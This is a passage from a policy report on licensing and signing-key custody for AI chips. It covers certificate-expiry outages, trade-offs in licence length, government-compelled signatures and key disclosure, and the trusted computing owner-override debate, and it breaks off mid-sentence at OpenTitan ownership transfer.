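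Mozilla knew that the certificate was about to expire and had already generated a replacement. *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019) found that the signing teams thought the browser ignored certificate dates. The browser teams knew that it ignored the date on each add-on's own certificate, but may not have realised that it still checked the date on the intermediate certificate. The report recommends running test machines with their clocks set to a future date. A chipmaker could do something similar by letting licences expire on a few test chips before each release.

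A Chromecast plays video or music from a phone on a television or speaker. Google's apps began to reject two models because the certificate authority that vouched for their identity had expired, according to PhoneArena's *Is your Chromecast still dead after last week’s outage* (2025). Google had announced both models nine and a half years earlier. 9to5Google's *[Fixed] Chromecast (2nd gen) and Audio can’t Cast in ‘Untrusted’ outage* (2025) noted that the devices still ran, and Slashdot's *As Chromecast Outage Drags On, Fix Could Be Days To Weeks Away* reported that unofficial apps such as VLC could still use them. An attestation scheme for AI chips could fail in the same way, leaving working chips that no customer's software will accept.

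Google identified the cause after two days. Owners who had tried a factory reset couldn't set up their devices again, and Google's *Regarding an issue with Chromecast 2nd gen and Chromecast Audio* (2025) shows that the repair for them didn't reach everyone until 20 March. Notebookcheck reports that some owners got round the problem by setting the date back to before 9 March. Changing the date wouldn't get round a licence that counts clock cycles.

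### What happened to Secure Boot in 2026

Microsoft chose a mostly fail-open default for Secure Boot on PCs. The certificates it issued in 2011 expired on 24 June, 27 June and 19 October 2026, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Microsoft Secure Boot Certificate Expiration 2026*. Microsoft had said in *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) that a computer without the 2023 replacements would still start and install ordinary updates, but would get no new protections for the start-up process. Maldonado (2026) confirmed this in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente*, five days after the last expiry.

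Most PC owners probably noticed nothing. Windows Latest's *Microsoft released the Windows 11 Secure Boot update for all PCs* (2026) describes a cautious rollout over almost two years. By June the rollout had covered the vast majority of supported consumer PCs for which Microsoft had diagnostic data. Microsoft (2026) acknowledged on 29 June that some computers couldn't take the new certificates.

This default avoided a mass outage, but it also keeps old software trusted for longer. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* explains that Secure Boot ignores a certificate's expiry date when it checks a signature. ESET, a security company, had found 11 old start-up programs, all signed by Microsoft, that let an attacker get past Secure Boot. Microsoft banned them on 9 June 2026, 18 days before their certificate expired. Without the ban, computers would have kept accepting them after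 it expired.

Computers that missed the new certificates can't receive later revocations, so they become less secure with each newly discovered flaw. Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) adds that newer operating systems or hardware may eventually fail to load on them.

The default is stricter for the next set of certificates, which computers use to recognise Microsoft's update servers. These certificates expire on 17 May and 19 June 2027, and computers that aren't ready will then get no updates from that service, according to Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026). Administrators of supported versions of Windows can still download the missing update from a separate catalogue and install it themselves.

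All these repairs came from companies that still existed and wanted their products to work. A signer that had gone bankrupt or lost its HSMs in a war could be unavailable for much longer than eight days.

### 100,000 chips on 90-day licences

Suppose an authority licenses 100,000 chips for 90 days at a time. If expiry dates are evenly spread and nobody renews early, about 1,111 chips need a new licence each day. If the authority can't issue licences for nine days, about 10,000 chips stop. The first to stop are idle for nine days and the last for a few hours, so the owners lose about 45,000 chip-days of computing.

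If every chip renews when it has 30 days left, and the new licence replaces the old one, an outage shorter than 30 days stops no chips. But if the authority stops licensing a user just after a renewal, that user can carry on for almost 90 days. If the new licence added to the remaining time, as it would on Petrie's meter if the chip accepted it early, the user could carry on for almost 120 days.

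More generally, take N chips with licences of L days that they renew with B days left. An outage of D days, where D is between B and L, stops

N × (D − B) / (L − B)

chips. A barred user can keep running for between B and L days.

| Licence | Renewed with | Chips stopped by a 9-day outage | Chips stopped by a 39-day outage | Time left for a barred user | Licences signed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
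| 90 days | 0 days left | 10,000 | 43,333 | 0 to 90 days | 1,111 |
| 90 days | 30 days left | None | 15,000 | 30 to 90 days | 1,667 |
| 35 days | 30 days left | None | 100,000 | 30 to 35 days | 20,000 |
| 7 days | 0 days left | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 to 7 days | 14,286 |

The 35-day licence seems the best of these if the signer can handle the volume. It survives the same 30-day outage as the 90-day licence with early renewal, and it removes a barred user up to 55 days sooner. But if an outage lasts longer than 30 days, the whole fleet stops within the next five days.

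Every licence length involves a trade-off, because a licence that protects honest users through a 30-day outage also gives barred users at least 30 days of use. A grace period has the same trade-off. Reducing the chips' speed softens it a little. A month at half speed gives a barred user 15 days' worth of computing, but it also halves an honest user's capacity.

### Absence and refusal look the same to a chip

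The trade-off exists because a chip receives no licence whether the signer is unavailable or has refused to issue one. The signer could issue a signed refusal, but the owner it bars wouldn't deliver it to the chip. The owner can also fake an outage by unplugging a network cable. A fully fail-open licence therefore restrains only owners willing to obey it. Secure Boot can be lenient because most owners want the protection it offers.

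During a long outage, a backup signer could keep honest users' chips running while refusing barred users. It would have a current list of barred users and its own key, which chips would accept only for short extensions of perhaps 14 days. This would allow a shorter buffer, but it would add another key that somebody could steal. Splitting the licence key among several holders also makes an outage less likely, if the number of holders needed to sign isn't too high.

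The chipmaker could also get stranded chips working again by signing firmware that suspends the licence check, much as Mozilla suspended its own checks. The same power lets a chipmaker override a regulator, so the two would need to agree in advance when the chipmaker may use it.

### Who bears the cost

Under a fail-closed default, an outage harms honest users, some more than others. A hospital that installed all 40 of its chips on the same day would probably have 40 licences that expire together. In the nine-day example, one in ten such hospitals would lose all 40 chips and the rest would lose none. The authority could stagger the expiry dates within each site, so that each hospital would lose about four chips instead. Staggering would help a large training run less, since a job that uses thousands of chips in step may stall when a few of them stop.

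Longer licences for small users would help more. Forty chips are far too few to train a leading AI model, so a hospital could have a one-year licence at little risk, as long as the authority checked that the chips stayed there. Large data centers could have short licences, with staff to manage them.

Cloud customers don't deal with the signer and may not know it exists. They would depend on their provider to renew on time, and a refund of the rental fee might cover little of their loss. A default can also give customers work to do. Microsoft's *Secure Boot certificate updates for Linux on Azure virtual machines* (2026) warned that some Linux machines on Azure might have trouble starting if the organisations managing them didn't apply the new certificates in time. Operators of Windows servers that lacked the certificates also had to install them by hand, according to Microsoft's *Windows Server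 Secure Boot playbook for certificates expiring in 2026* (2026).

States that depend on a foreign signer are in the weakest position. If licences stopped during a trade dispute, their governments couldn't be sure whether the cause was a technical fault or political pressure. They would probably ask for licences that last a long time, a stock of licences signed in advance or a share of the key. Each would make it harder for the exporting country to cut them off, so the exporter would have reason to refuse.

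A fail-open default protects all these users but shifts the risk to the people the rule was meant to protect, who could be the general public if the rule exists to stop a dangerous training run. A default that blocks only updates leaves the owner with unrepaired security flaws, as on the PCs that did not receive the 2023 certificates.

### The signer as a target

A fail-closed default also gives attackers a reason to target the signer. Someone who wanted to stop a country's AI chips could put one signing office out of action for longer than the buffer, instead of having to damage many data centers. They could do this without stealing the key, by using ransomware, cutting the power or destroying the HSMs. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the 45,000 chip-days lost in the nine-day example are worth about $2.2 million. The pressure to pay a ransom would grow each day as more chips stopped.

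Attackers have less reason to cause an outage if the buffer keeps chips working until it ends. Thirty days would usually be long enough to restore a backup at a second site, so the same buffer that gives barred users extra time also makes the signer safer. A buffer of a few weeks therefore seems worthwhile for fail-closed chips. A second site in the same country would protect against fire or sabotage, but not against a government that ordered both sites to stop signing.

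## Court cases and statutes: when governments compel signatures or keys

A government that wants a signature doesn't have to steal a key. It can order the holder to use it, and often forbid the holder to tell anyone. Such orders make four different demands:

| Demand | Leading example | What the government gains | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the key | Lavabit, United States, 2013 | Unlimited use of the key without the company's help | The company complied, and the appeal court didn't decide whether the law allowed the demand |
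| Sign this code | Apple, United States, 2016 | One signature per order | Two lower-court judges disagreed, and no appeal court ruled |
| Build or keep a capability | Apple, Britain, 2025 | Help whenever it asks | A tribunal expects to hear the main challenge in the first half of 2027 |
| Keep silent | The same British notice | Time before anyone can object | The tribunal allowed public confirmation of the notice, but its contents are still secret |

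All these cases arose because investigators wanted to read private data. None involved an AI chip, but the legal arguments about Apple's signing key apply to chipmakers with little change.

### Lavabit and the demand for a key

Lavabit was a small American email service with about 400,000 users. In June 2013 the FBI obtained a court order to record whom one user was writing to and when, but not what the messages contained. The user was almost certainly Edward Snowden, who had just leaked NSA documents. Lavabit encrypted the traffic between its users and its servers, so the FBI would need the company's private keys to read the data its recording device collected.

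Agee (2014), in *In re: Under Seal*, the appeal court's opinion, describes how the dispute escalated:

- On 28 June a magistrate judge ordered Lavabit to supply the data unencrypted. Its owner, Ladar Levison, refused.
- On 13 July Levison offered to collect the data himself for $2,000 and deliver it after 60 days. The government wanted it in real time and had no way to check his work, so it declined.
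- On 16 July the district court issued a warrant that covered the encryption keys.
- On 1 August the judge gave Levison a day to hand them over. He supplied an 11-page printout in 4-point type, most of it illegible.
- On 5 August the judge imposed a penalty of $5,000 a day. Levison delivered usable keys two days later and closed the service.

Lavabit had only five key pairs for all its users, so keys obtained to monitor one account could expose everyone's traffic. The judge thought it reasonable to expect the government not to collect other users' data. A firmware key poses the same problem on a larger scale, because a court order can limit how officials use the key but not which chips will accept firmware signed with it.

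The appeal court upheld the penalty in April 2014 without deciding whether the government can demand private keys. The judges refused to consider Levison's fuller arguments because he had raised only a one-sentence objection to the original order in the lower court. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Lavabit, also reads the decision as leaving the question open. The daily penalty had led Levison to hand over the keys long before the appeal.

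Once Lavabit closed, its keys could not be used to monitor future messages. A chipmaker's signing key would still work after the company shut down, because the key that its chips use to check signatures is fused into them. The company could destroy the private key before an order arrived, but it could then never issue another update signed with that key. Destroying it after an order arrived would probably be a crime.

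### Apple and the demand for a signature

In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered one attacker's work iPhone, which was locked. His employer owned the phone and agreed to a search. The FBI wanted to try every possible passcode, but the phone might erase its data after ten wrong attempts.

The US District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) told Apple to provide signed software that would do three things:

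- disable the automatic erasure
- let the FBI submit passcodes electronically
- remove the software's delays between attempts

The software would run only in temporary memory and only on that phone, whose identity number Apple would write into the code.

The court relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders they need to do their work. In 1977 the Supreme Court had used the act to make a telephone company help with surveillance, after weighing how closely the company was connected to the matter, how much the order would burden it and whether investigators needed its help.

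The US government (2016) argued that Apple stayed close to its phones long after selling them because its devices reject software Apple hasn't signed, a fact the government called pivotal. The same argument would apply to any chipmaker that alone can sign its firmware. It would be much weaker against a company whose customers hold the keys, as makers of Jetson-based devices do.

The labour burden looked small, since Apple estimated that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks, and the government offered to pay. Apple (2016) replied that the main burden would come later, because the FBI's director had told Congress that he would "of course" return to the courts with more phones. It also argued that a court shouldn't use an old procedural law to require software that Congress had so far declined to require, and that forcing Apple to write and sign code it considered dangerous would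 violate its right to free speech by compelling it to endorse that code.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the software could stay limited to one phone. The government pointed out that anyone who changed the identity number would invalidate the signature. Apple answered that, once the software existed, preparing it for another phone would take only minutes. Both were right, because the signature check would stop a thief from altering a copied file to run on another phone, but it wouldn't stop a second court from ordering Apple to sign again. The same would be true of firmware locked to one AI chip's identity number.

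The government said in a footnote that it hadn't demanded Apple's source code and signing key because it thought Apple would like that even less. It added that handing them over might be an alternative if Apple preferred to save its programmers the work, and cited the Lavabit decision. Apple called the security implications "catastrophic". A chipmaker that persuades a court not to make it write code could therefore face a more dangerous demand for its source code and signing key.

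### The New York ruling and the missing appeal

A New York judge reached the opposite conclusion while the California dispute was still going on. Orenstein (2016), in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc. to Assist*, refused to make Apple unlock a drug suspect's iPhone. The job was easier than the one in California because the phone ran older software that Apple could bypass without writing a new operating system. Apple had helped in at least 70 cases before it began to object.

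Orenstein held that courts can't use the All Writs Act to create a power that Congress has considered and not adopted. He added that he would have refused anyway:

- Apple had no part in the crime, and the suspect had locked his own phone.
- The burden included damage to Apple's reputation and being made to act against its values, as well as staff time.
- The government had given conflicting accounts of whether it could open such phones without Apple.

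He had asked the government whether its reasoning would let a court force a drug company to supply drugs for executions despite the company's moral objection. The government replied that it would depend on the facts, which he took as a sign that its theory had no clear limit.

Neither case reached an appeal court. The FBI got into the San Bernardino phone with an outside company's help, so the dispute no longer had practical effect. The US District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (2016) cancelled the earlier order and dismissed both sides' motions. In New York, the government asked a more senior judge to overrule Orenstein, then dropped the request in April 2016 when someone supplied the passcode.

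Decisions by magistrate judges don't bind other courts, so a chipmaker that received a similar order today would have good arguments against it but couldn't be confident of winning. The law could stay unsettled, because the government has reason to avoid a test case it might lose.

### Britain's notices

In Britain, section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the home secretary, with a judicial commissioner's approval, give a telecommunications operator a "technical capability notice". The notice can require the operator to maintain the ability to remove encryption it applied. The operator may not reveal the notice without permission.

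Apple received such a notice about its iCloud storage service, which has about 40 million British users according to Liberty (2026), a human rights group challenging these powers. The dispute concerned an optional feature that keeps the encryption keys on users' own devices, so Apple can't read their files. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain in February 2025 and apparently complied with the notice that way, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026).

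Apple also challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about secret surveillance. In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand where it affected Americans. Six weeks later the *Financial Times* reported a new order. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought another in July 2026.

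A duty of silence limited what Apple could tell its own government. The tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), quote a letter in which two members of the US Congress wrote that Britain let the company brief the attorney general and the vice-president but not discuss the details with Congress. The tribunal also heard part of the case without the campaigners, and another part without the campaigners or Apple.

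On 19 November 2026 the judges ruled that the parties could publicly confirm the notice. The government had failed to show that confirmation would damage national security, according to a summary from a barristers' chambers with members on both sides (Crane, 2026, *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*). The judges inferred that the government itself had authorised briefings to the press. They didn't decide whether the notice was lawful.

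Apple spent about 21 months unable to confirm an order that newspapers around the world had reported. A less famous company, under a government that disclosed less, might never have been able to confirm such an order. A public log of firmware releases could expose a secret release even if the order behind it stayed hidden.

A British government spokesperson told Martin that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, post or car, and that online data should be no different. The government also argued that elected ministers and independent judges should make such decisions, rather than company boards. These are strong arguments against letting a chipmaker ignore every state, but weaker ones for keeping the general rules secret, since voters need to know the rules before they can judge them.

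### Australia's limit and China's duties

Under Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018, a technical assistance notice requires a company to use an ability it already has, while a technical capability notice can require it to build a new one. Revealing either notice without authority can bring up to five years in prison.

Neither notice may require a company to build a "systemic weakness" into its products. The Act defines this as a weakness that affects a whole class of technology, but excludes weaknesses introduced selectively into equipment connected with a particular person. Even a targeted weakness is unlawful if it creates a material risk that outsiders could access other people's secure information.

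For an AI chip, the limit would probably work as follows:

- Firmware that removed a security check from every chip of one model would be a systemic weakness.
- Handing over the firmware key would probably count as one too, because the key works on every chip that trusts it.
- Firmware that ran only on ten chips belonging to one suspect would probably be permissible.

The San Bernardino software would fall close to this last example, and Apple and the FBI could have argued for years about whether it created a material risk for other phones. The Australian limit still gives a key holder a specific legal ground for refusing the most dangerous demands.

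Chinese law imposes much broader duties, and its limits are less visible. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep what they learn about it secret. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security agencies. The Counter-Terrorism Law of 2015 specifically mentions decryption.

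Chinese officials and the electronics company Huawei have denied that these laws oblige companies to install back doors. They point out that the intelligence law also requires agencies to act lawfully and respect people's rights. Critics reply that a company has no independent court in which to enforce those limits. For anyone planning key custody, the critics have the stronger argument. No Chinese company is publicly known to have defeated an order under these laws, so a foreign government would be unwise to rely on a Chinese company to refuse one.

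### The Clipper chip: two holders, one government

The United States tried a government custody scheme of its own in April 1993, when the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip. The NSA had designed it to encrypt telephone calls while letting investigators listen with legal authorisation. Each chip had a unique 80-bit key K, which the government split into two parts:

K = K₁ ⊕ K₂

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. If K₁ is 0110 and K₂ is 1101, K is 1011. As with Shamir's shares, one part alone gives no information about K. NIST kept one part and the Treasury Department the other. Investigators who obtained both could decrypt a data field that the chip sent with each call and recover the key that encrypted the conversation.

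Critics objected that both agencies belonged to the executive branch and answered to the same president. The attorney general's rules for releasing the parts of a key also gave people under surveillance no right to object in court if officials broke them. Other critics disliked the secret encryption algorithm, or doubted that foreign customers would buy telephones whose keys were in Washington. Criminals could also avoid the system by using other encryption.

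In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a technical flaw as well. The chip checked the data field with only a 16-bit checksum, so a user could try random fields until one passed. This took about 65,536 (2¹⁶) attempts on average, or about 42 minutes on the device he tested. The call was still encrypted, but investigators couldn't recover its key from the false field.

The Clipper scheme had effectively died by 1996 because few people outside the government wanted the telephones, so nobody learned whether the two agencies would have resisted an improper request. Buyers of AI chips have fewer alternatives, so a licensing scheme might survive with equally weak safeguards. For example, splitting a licence key between the US Commerce and Energy Departments would protect it from a thief or a corrupt official in one department, but not from the president, who oversees both.

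### A US chipmaker with the firmware key

Suppose a US chipmaker alone holds the firmware key, and federal agents with a warrant to search a suspect's 200 chips ask it to sign a release that unlocks the data on them. The chipmaker could raise all of Apple's objections, but the agents might well win, because the chipmaker is as close to its chips as Apple was to its phones, and a release that only changed a setting would take less work than Apple was asked to do.

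The All Writs Act would be a poor basis for ordering a firmware release that disabled every chip in a foreign country, because courts can use it only to support cases already before them. The US government would more likely use export controls. It can tell a company by letter that a product now needs a licence, as it did for Nvidia's A100 and H100 in August 2022 and H20 in April 2025. It could then make a particular firmware rule a condition of the licence. The chipmaker could refuse to sign the firmware but would lose the sales. Congress could also write the duty into law, which is the approach of the Chip Security Act.

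Export law is better suited to stopping signatures than to compelling them. After the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in May 2019, Google stopped supplying its apps and services for Huawei's new phones, though a temporary licence let Google keep updating existing phones until August 2020. A similar order could stop a chipmaker from sending licences or firmware to a blacklisted owner. Fail-closed chips would then stop working when their allowances ran out.

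Governments have legitimate reasons for such orders. A country that permits the export of powerful chips has an interest in cutting off a buyer who lied about their use, and it may have no practical way to get the hardware back. But a government could also use the same order to apply pressure in an unrelated trade dispute.

A foreign government has less power over this chipmaker. Britain or China could penalise its local staff, property and sales, but neither could seize an HSM in California. A chipmaker could respond by withdrawing its product from the country, as Apple did with its encryption feature, but one with large sales there might prefer to sign. Britain's law covers only telecommunications operators, so a cloud company is probably an easier target than a chipmaker. Australia's law covers a wider range of equipment and software suppliers.

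### A key split among three countries

Suppose independent companies in the United States, Britain and Japan each hold one share of the firmware key, and any two can sign. An American court could make the US company surrender its share or take part in signing, but a signature would still require a second company. The American and British governments, which cooperate closely on intelligence, could still issue parallel orders. Replacing the British company with a Chinese one would make such cooperation unlikely, but it would also make disagreements over ordinary releases more likely.

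Splitting the signing key among three holders makes secret orders much harder to carry out, which may be its greatest benefit. The US company might be legally bound to silence, but it would have to ask another company to help sign, and that company could ask why. A government could get around this by ordering a shared supplier to build in a capability. A company that wrote the signing software for all three holders could add a function that copied their shares of the key, so the holders should use software from different countries.

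The companies also have to be independently owned. US courts can order a company to produce material it controls abroad, and the 2018 CLOUD Act confirms this for data held by communications providers. If the American company owned the other two, a judge might order it to instruct them to comply, so having offices in three countries would add little protection.

Splitting only the licence key would achieve far less, because a US chipmaker that still signed the firmware alone could replace that key. If the British and Japanese holders refused to let an American AI company exceed its computing allowance, the US government could order the chipmaker to sign firmware that trusts a different licence key, and the AI company would willingly install it. The two holders would then lose all control over those chips, even if no one had stolen or surrendered a share.

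The split licence key would still offer some protection against a cutoff. If Washington ordered the US company to stop licensing Japanese chips, the other two could keep licensing them without it. To stop the chips through firmware, Washington would have to hide the change in a release that Japanese owners were willing to install. So this arrangement does more to protect a country from losing its own chips than to assure it that the United States is keeping to the rules.

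### An international body with legal immunity

A body created by treaty could have stronger protection than any company. The United Nations is immune from legal process under a 1946 convention, and officials may not search its premises or seize its property. A key-holding body with similar protections could refuse an order to surrender its key, sign a release or keep silent, and a national court would normally have to dismiss any case brought to enforce it.

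The body's immunity would depend heavily on the wording of its treaty. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court ruled that international organisations relying on a general American statute have only the immunity of a foreign government, which can be sued over many commercial activities. A body that sold chip licences might therefore be open to lawsuits. Its treaty should state that signing is an official function and that its HSMs are immune from seizure.

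Even full immunity for the key holder wouldn't protect everyone it depends on. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, even though the court has immunities. The Associated Press later reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account, though Microsoft said it hadn't stopped serving the court. A government could put similar pressure on the key holder's staff, its bank or the maker of its HSMs. The host country could also cut off the key holder's power or refuse visas to its employees. Those actions would breach the treaty but take effect immediately.

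| Order | US chipmaker | Three companies, any two can sign | International body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the key | Can contest it, but must obey a final order | Each can surrender only one share | Can refuse |
| Sign this code | Can contest it, with an uncertain result | One government isn't enough, but two allies are | Can refuse, unless its members instruct it to sign |
| Build a capability | Depends on the country's law | Can resist unless they share a supplier | Can refuse, but its suppliers can't |
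| Keep silent | Must usually obey | The second signer learns of the request | Can refuse |
| Stop signing | Must obey | The other two can continue | Can refuse, but the host can obstruct it |

If a US company still signs the firmware alone, the international body's advantages disappear, as do those of a split licence key. Washington could direct its demand to the company and would not need to challenge the body's immunity.

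Immunity also protects a body from people with good reason to sue it. UN peacekeepers from Nepal brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. American courts dismissed the victims' claim because the UN was immune. If a key-holding body wrongly stopped a hospital's chips, the hospital could also be unable to sue. The treaty could create an independent tribunal to hear such complaints and award compensation, without giving any national court power over the key.

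### Emergencies

Emergencies are the best argument against making a key too hard for any one government to use. If the police discovered someone using 1,000 rented chips to attack hospital computers, people could die while the police waited a day for three countries to give approval.

One answer is to give each government a separate key that can only pause named chips, for at most 72 hours, and to keep the firmware key under joint control. Mistakenly pausing 1,000 chips for the full 72 hours would cost about $144,000 at $2 per chip-hour, which the government responsible could repay. The chips could count the pauses, so that nobody could extend one indefinitely without the other holders' consent. Anyone who stole a pause key could cause expensive interruptions but couldn't loosen any rule.

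This would work for rented chips because the cloud company would deliver the order. But the company could also switch the chips off itself, so the emergency key would mainly be useful where the operator was slow or uncooperative but still had to keep its chips connected. The owner of a hidden cluster would never pass the order on, so the police would have to find the building.

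## The trusted computing dispute: the owner's keys against the vendor's keys

Long before anyone proposed licences for AI chips, engineers and campaigners argued over whether a computer's owner or its maker should control it. The argument was fiercest between 2002 and 2005, when the PC industry planned to put a security chip in every computer. Much of it applies directly to AI chips, although cloud computing has changed who benefits from some of the proposals.

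### What the industry wanted

The Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), whose members included Microsoft, Intel, IBM and HP, published the first specification for the trusted platform module (TPM). The alliance later became the Trusted Computing Group. Pearson, in *Trusted Computing Platforms, the Next Security Solution*, described the aim as letting people judge whether they could trust the computers they dealt with. A TPM helps with this as follows:

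1. As the PC starts, each program hashes the next one and sends the hash to the TPM.
2. The TPM hashes that value together with the current contents of a register and stores the result. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value, so the final contents depend on everything that ran.
3. When an outsider sends a random number N, the TPM signs N together with the register contents P, using a private key that never leaves the chip.

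This signed report is a form of attestation. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old report. The TPM can also "seal" a secret, encrypting it so that the chip releases it only when the registers hold particular values.

Microsoft's Palladium project would have gone further by giving processors a protected mode with its own small security kernel, called the nexus. In *An Overview of Palladium*, a set of Microsoft slides, LaMacchia promised that a PC would run any nexus and any application the user chose. But a website or a film company could ask for a report of which nexus a PC was running and refuse to deal with anyone not using Microsoft's.

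### Anderson, Stallman and Safford

In *‘Trusted Computing’ Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson argued that trusted computing would move control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote its software. He gave the example of a law firm that wanted to leave Microsoft Office. If a thousand clients had sent it protected documents, it might need a signed permission from each of them to open the files in a rival program.

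Owners could switch the system off, but Anderson thought that by 2008 the consequences of doing so might be intolerable. He also saw a danger to national security. He suggested that a future American president might have one red button to launch missiles at China and another to turn off every PC there, and that the Chinese might fear the second more.

Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, called trusted computing "treacherous computing" in *Can You Trust Your Computer?* He warned that programs would keep downloading new rules and that some functions would stop if the owner blocked the downloads. Petrie's licences for AI chips would rely on the same kind of pressure that Stallman feared as an abuse, enforcing the rule by stopping a chip when its allowance runs out.

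David Safford (2002), in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA*, answered an earlier version of Anderson's FAQ. Safford worked at IBM and had tested a TPM, but he was giving his own views. He said that critics had confused the chip with Palladium and with copy protection, which he also disliked. His main corrections were:

- The chip answers requests and can't control what the PC runs.
- The specification contains no list of approved hardware or banned serial numbers.
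- The designers meant to protect an owner's data from outside attack, so they gave the chip little protection against the owner.
- An owner can disable the chip, or replace every key except the one that shows the chip is genuine.

Safford was right about the chip itself. Anderson's 2003 version describes it as a "passive monitoring component", though he attributed the difference to a new design. But Safford's corrections don't answer the worry about attestation, because a passive chip can still produce a report that a bank or software company requires. The third correction also shows how much harder AI chip governance is, because a governed chip has to resist an owner who has physical access to it and might gain millions of dollars by defeating it.

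### The owner override

Seth Schoen, a technologist at EFF, wanted to keep the TPM and change one feature. His *Give TCPA an Owner Override* proposed letting an owner who was physically present make the chip sign a report with register values of the owner's choice. In an ordinary report, the chip signs N and the true value, P. With the override, the owner picks another value, P*, and the chip signs N and P* with the same key, so an outsider can't tell the two reports apart.

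Suppose a bank accepts only Microsoft's browser. A customer installs a different browser and tells the PC's TPM to report the approved one, and the bank lets the customer in. A virus that alters the same PC can't order a false report, because that requires pressing a button on the machine or supplying the owner's credentials, so the TPM's report reveals the change. The bank can no longer use the report to control the owner's choices, but the report still detects changes the owner doesn't know about.

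The same feature makes the report useless to anyone who suspects the owner. Suppose an inspector believes that 5% of AI data centers have removed a licence check. If reports are always true, a center that reports approved firmware is almost certainly not one of them. With an override, a center that removed the check can send the same report as one that kept it, so the inspector's estimate stays at 5%.

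Schoen (2003), in *Trusted Computing*, conceded that the override would still let people cheat in online games and return false results to projects that borrow volunteers' computers. He thought this was acceptable because nobody had been able to prevent such cheating before. Princeton CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing* agreed that the override would remove most of the harm and keep most of the security benefits. According to Schoen, the companies in the group resisted the override.

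The legal scholar Stefan Bechtold, in *Owner Override* (2003), was less sure. A software company could still lock out rivals by sealing a shared secret to its own program, so the override might not solve the problem it was meant for. It would also damage every service that has to guard against dishonest users. He suggested a legal remedy instead, in which reports would always be true but companies could use them only for genuine security decisions. He admitted that a company can easily present an anticompetitive motive as a security concern.

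For AI chips, Bechtold's remedy is better than Schoen's, because a regulator needs true reports. A law could let a chipmaker use these reports to check licences and firmware versions but forbid using them to shut out a competitor's software. Somebody would have to enforce that law. The Trusted Computing Group called coercive uses of its technology inappropriate in its own principles but had no way to punish them, as Stanford CIS (2005) pointed out.

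### What manufacturers shipped

Microsoft never released Palladium in the form it had described. The TPM did appear in PCs, and for years it was used mainly to protect disk encryption keys and detect tampering. In a 2015 postscript to his essay, Stallman judged the TPMs then in PCs harmless because attempts to use them for copy protection had failed. Streaming services that want strong copy protection on a PC rely on the graphics chip instead.

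Stallman changed his mind in 2022, writing that the newer TPM 2 did support remote attestation and that Google was already using attestation on phones. Some banking apps refuse to run on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android, because it isn't an official Google release. Google engineers later proposed something similar for web browsers, and EFF's *WEI?* repeated Schoen's complaint that users would no longer be able to send an altered description of their device. Google dropped the proposal in 2023. Anderson's forecast for PCs was wrong for at least a decade, but he had correctly identified how owners would come under pressure.

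Boing Boing's *The coming civil war over general purpose computing* (2012) distinguished "lockdown", where a computer comes with a fixed list of trusted keys, from "certainty", where the owner chooses the list. Secure Boot on PCs offers some of each. When Microsoft introduced it with Windows 8 in 2012, its certification rules required makers of ordinary PCs to let owners turn it off or enrol their own keys. The same rules forbade this on tablets and other devices with ARM processors. To take control of a PC, an owner:

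1. opens the firmware settings and deletes the maker's Platform Key
2. installs a new Platform Key, which authorises changes to the other key lists
3. adds the public keys of the software the PC should accept
4. signs a bootloader with one of the matching private keys

The owner may have to keep a Microsoft key on the list, because many graphics cards contain start-up code signed with it. Even if the owner enrols their own keys, the maker of a PC with Boot Guard still signs the firmware that performs the Secure Boot check. The maker could therefore release firmware that no longer lets the owner choose the operating system.

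Free software developers tried to use copyright to get device owners the keys. TiVo had sold video recorders that ran Linux but wouldn't run modified versions of it. Version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), published in 2007, requires anyone who sells a consumer device with software under that licence to supply whatever the buyer needs to install a changed version, including keys. The maker doesn't have to reveal its own private key if the device lets buyers enrol theirs. Network operators may refuse access to a modified device that would disrupt the network. The requirement doesn't apply if nobody, including the maker, can change the software.

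This duty does almost nothing for owners of AI chips, because it covers only consumer products, the Linux kernel stayed on version 2 of the GPL, and Nvidia's GPU firmware isn't under the GPL.

Nvidia's graphics cards show what happens to owners without a key. Volunteers had written an independent Linux driver called Nouveau, partly by working out how the cards behaved. In 2014 Nvidia began to sell cards that needed signed firmware for important functions. The volunteers couldn't sign their own, and Nvidia didn't supply the firmware that manages power on those cards, so Nouveau couldn't raise them from their slow start-up speed. Newer cards improved only in 2024, when a Linux release let Nouveau use Nvidia's GSP-RM firmware to manage power. The signature requirement made owners' choice of driver depend on Nvidia's priorities, even though no rule limited what they could compute.

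### OpenTitan: keys that change hands

More recent designs give the manufacturer and the owner separate keys. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a security chip. Its manufacturer, the "silicon creator", signs the first updatable program, and the "silicon owner" signs everything after that. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* describes a sale like this:

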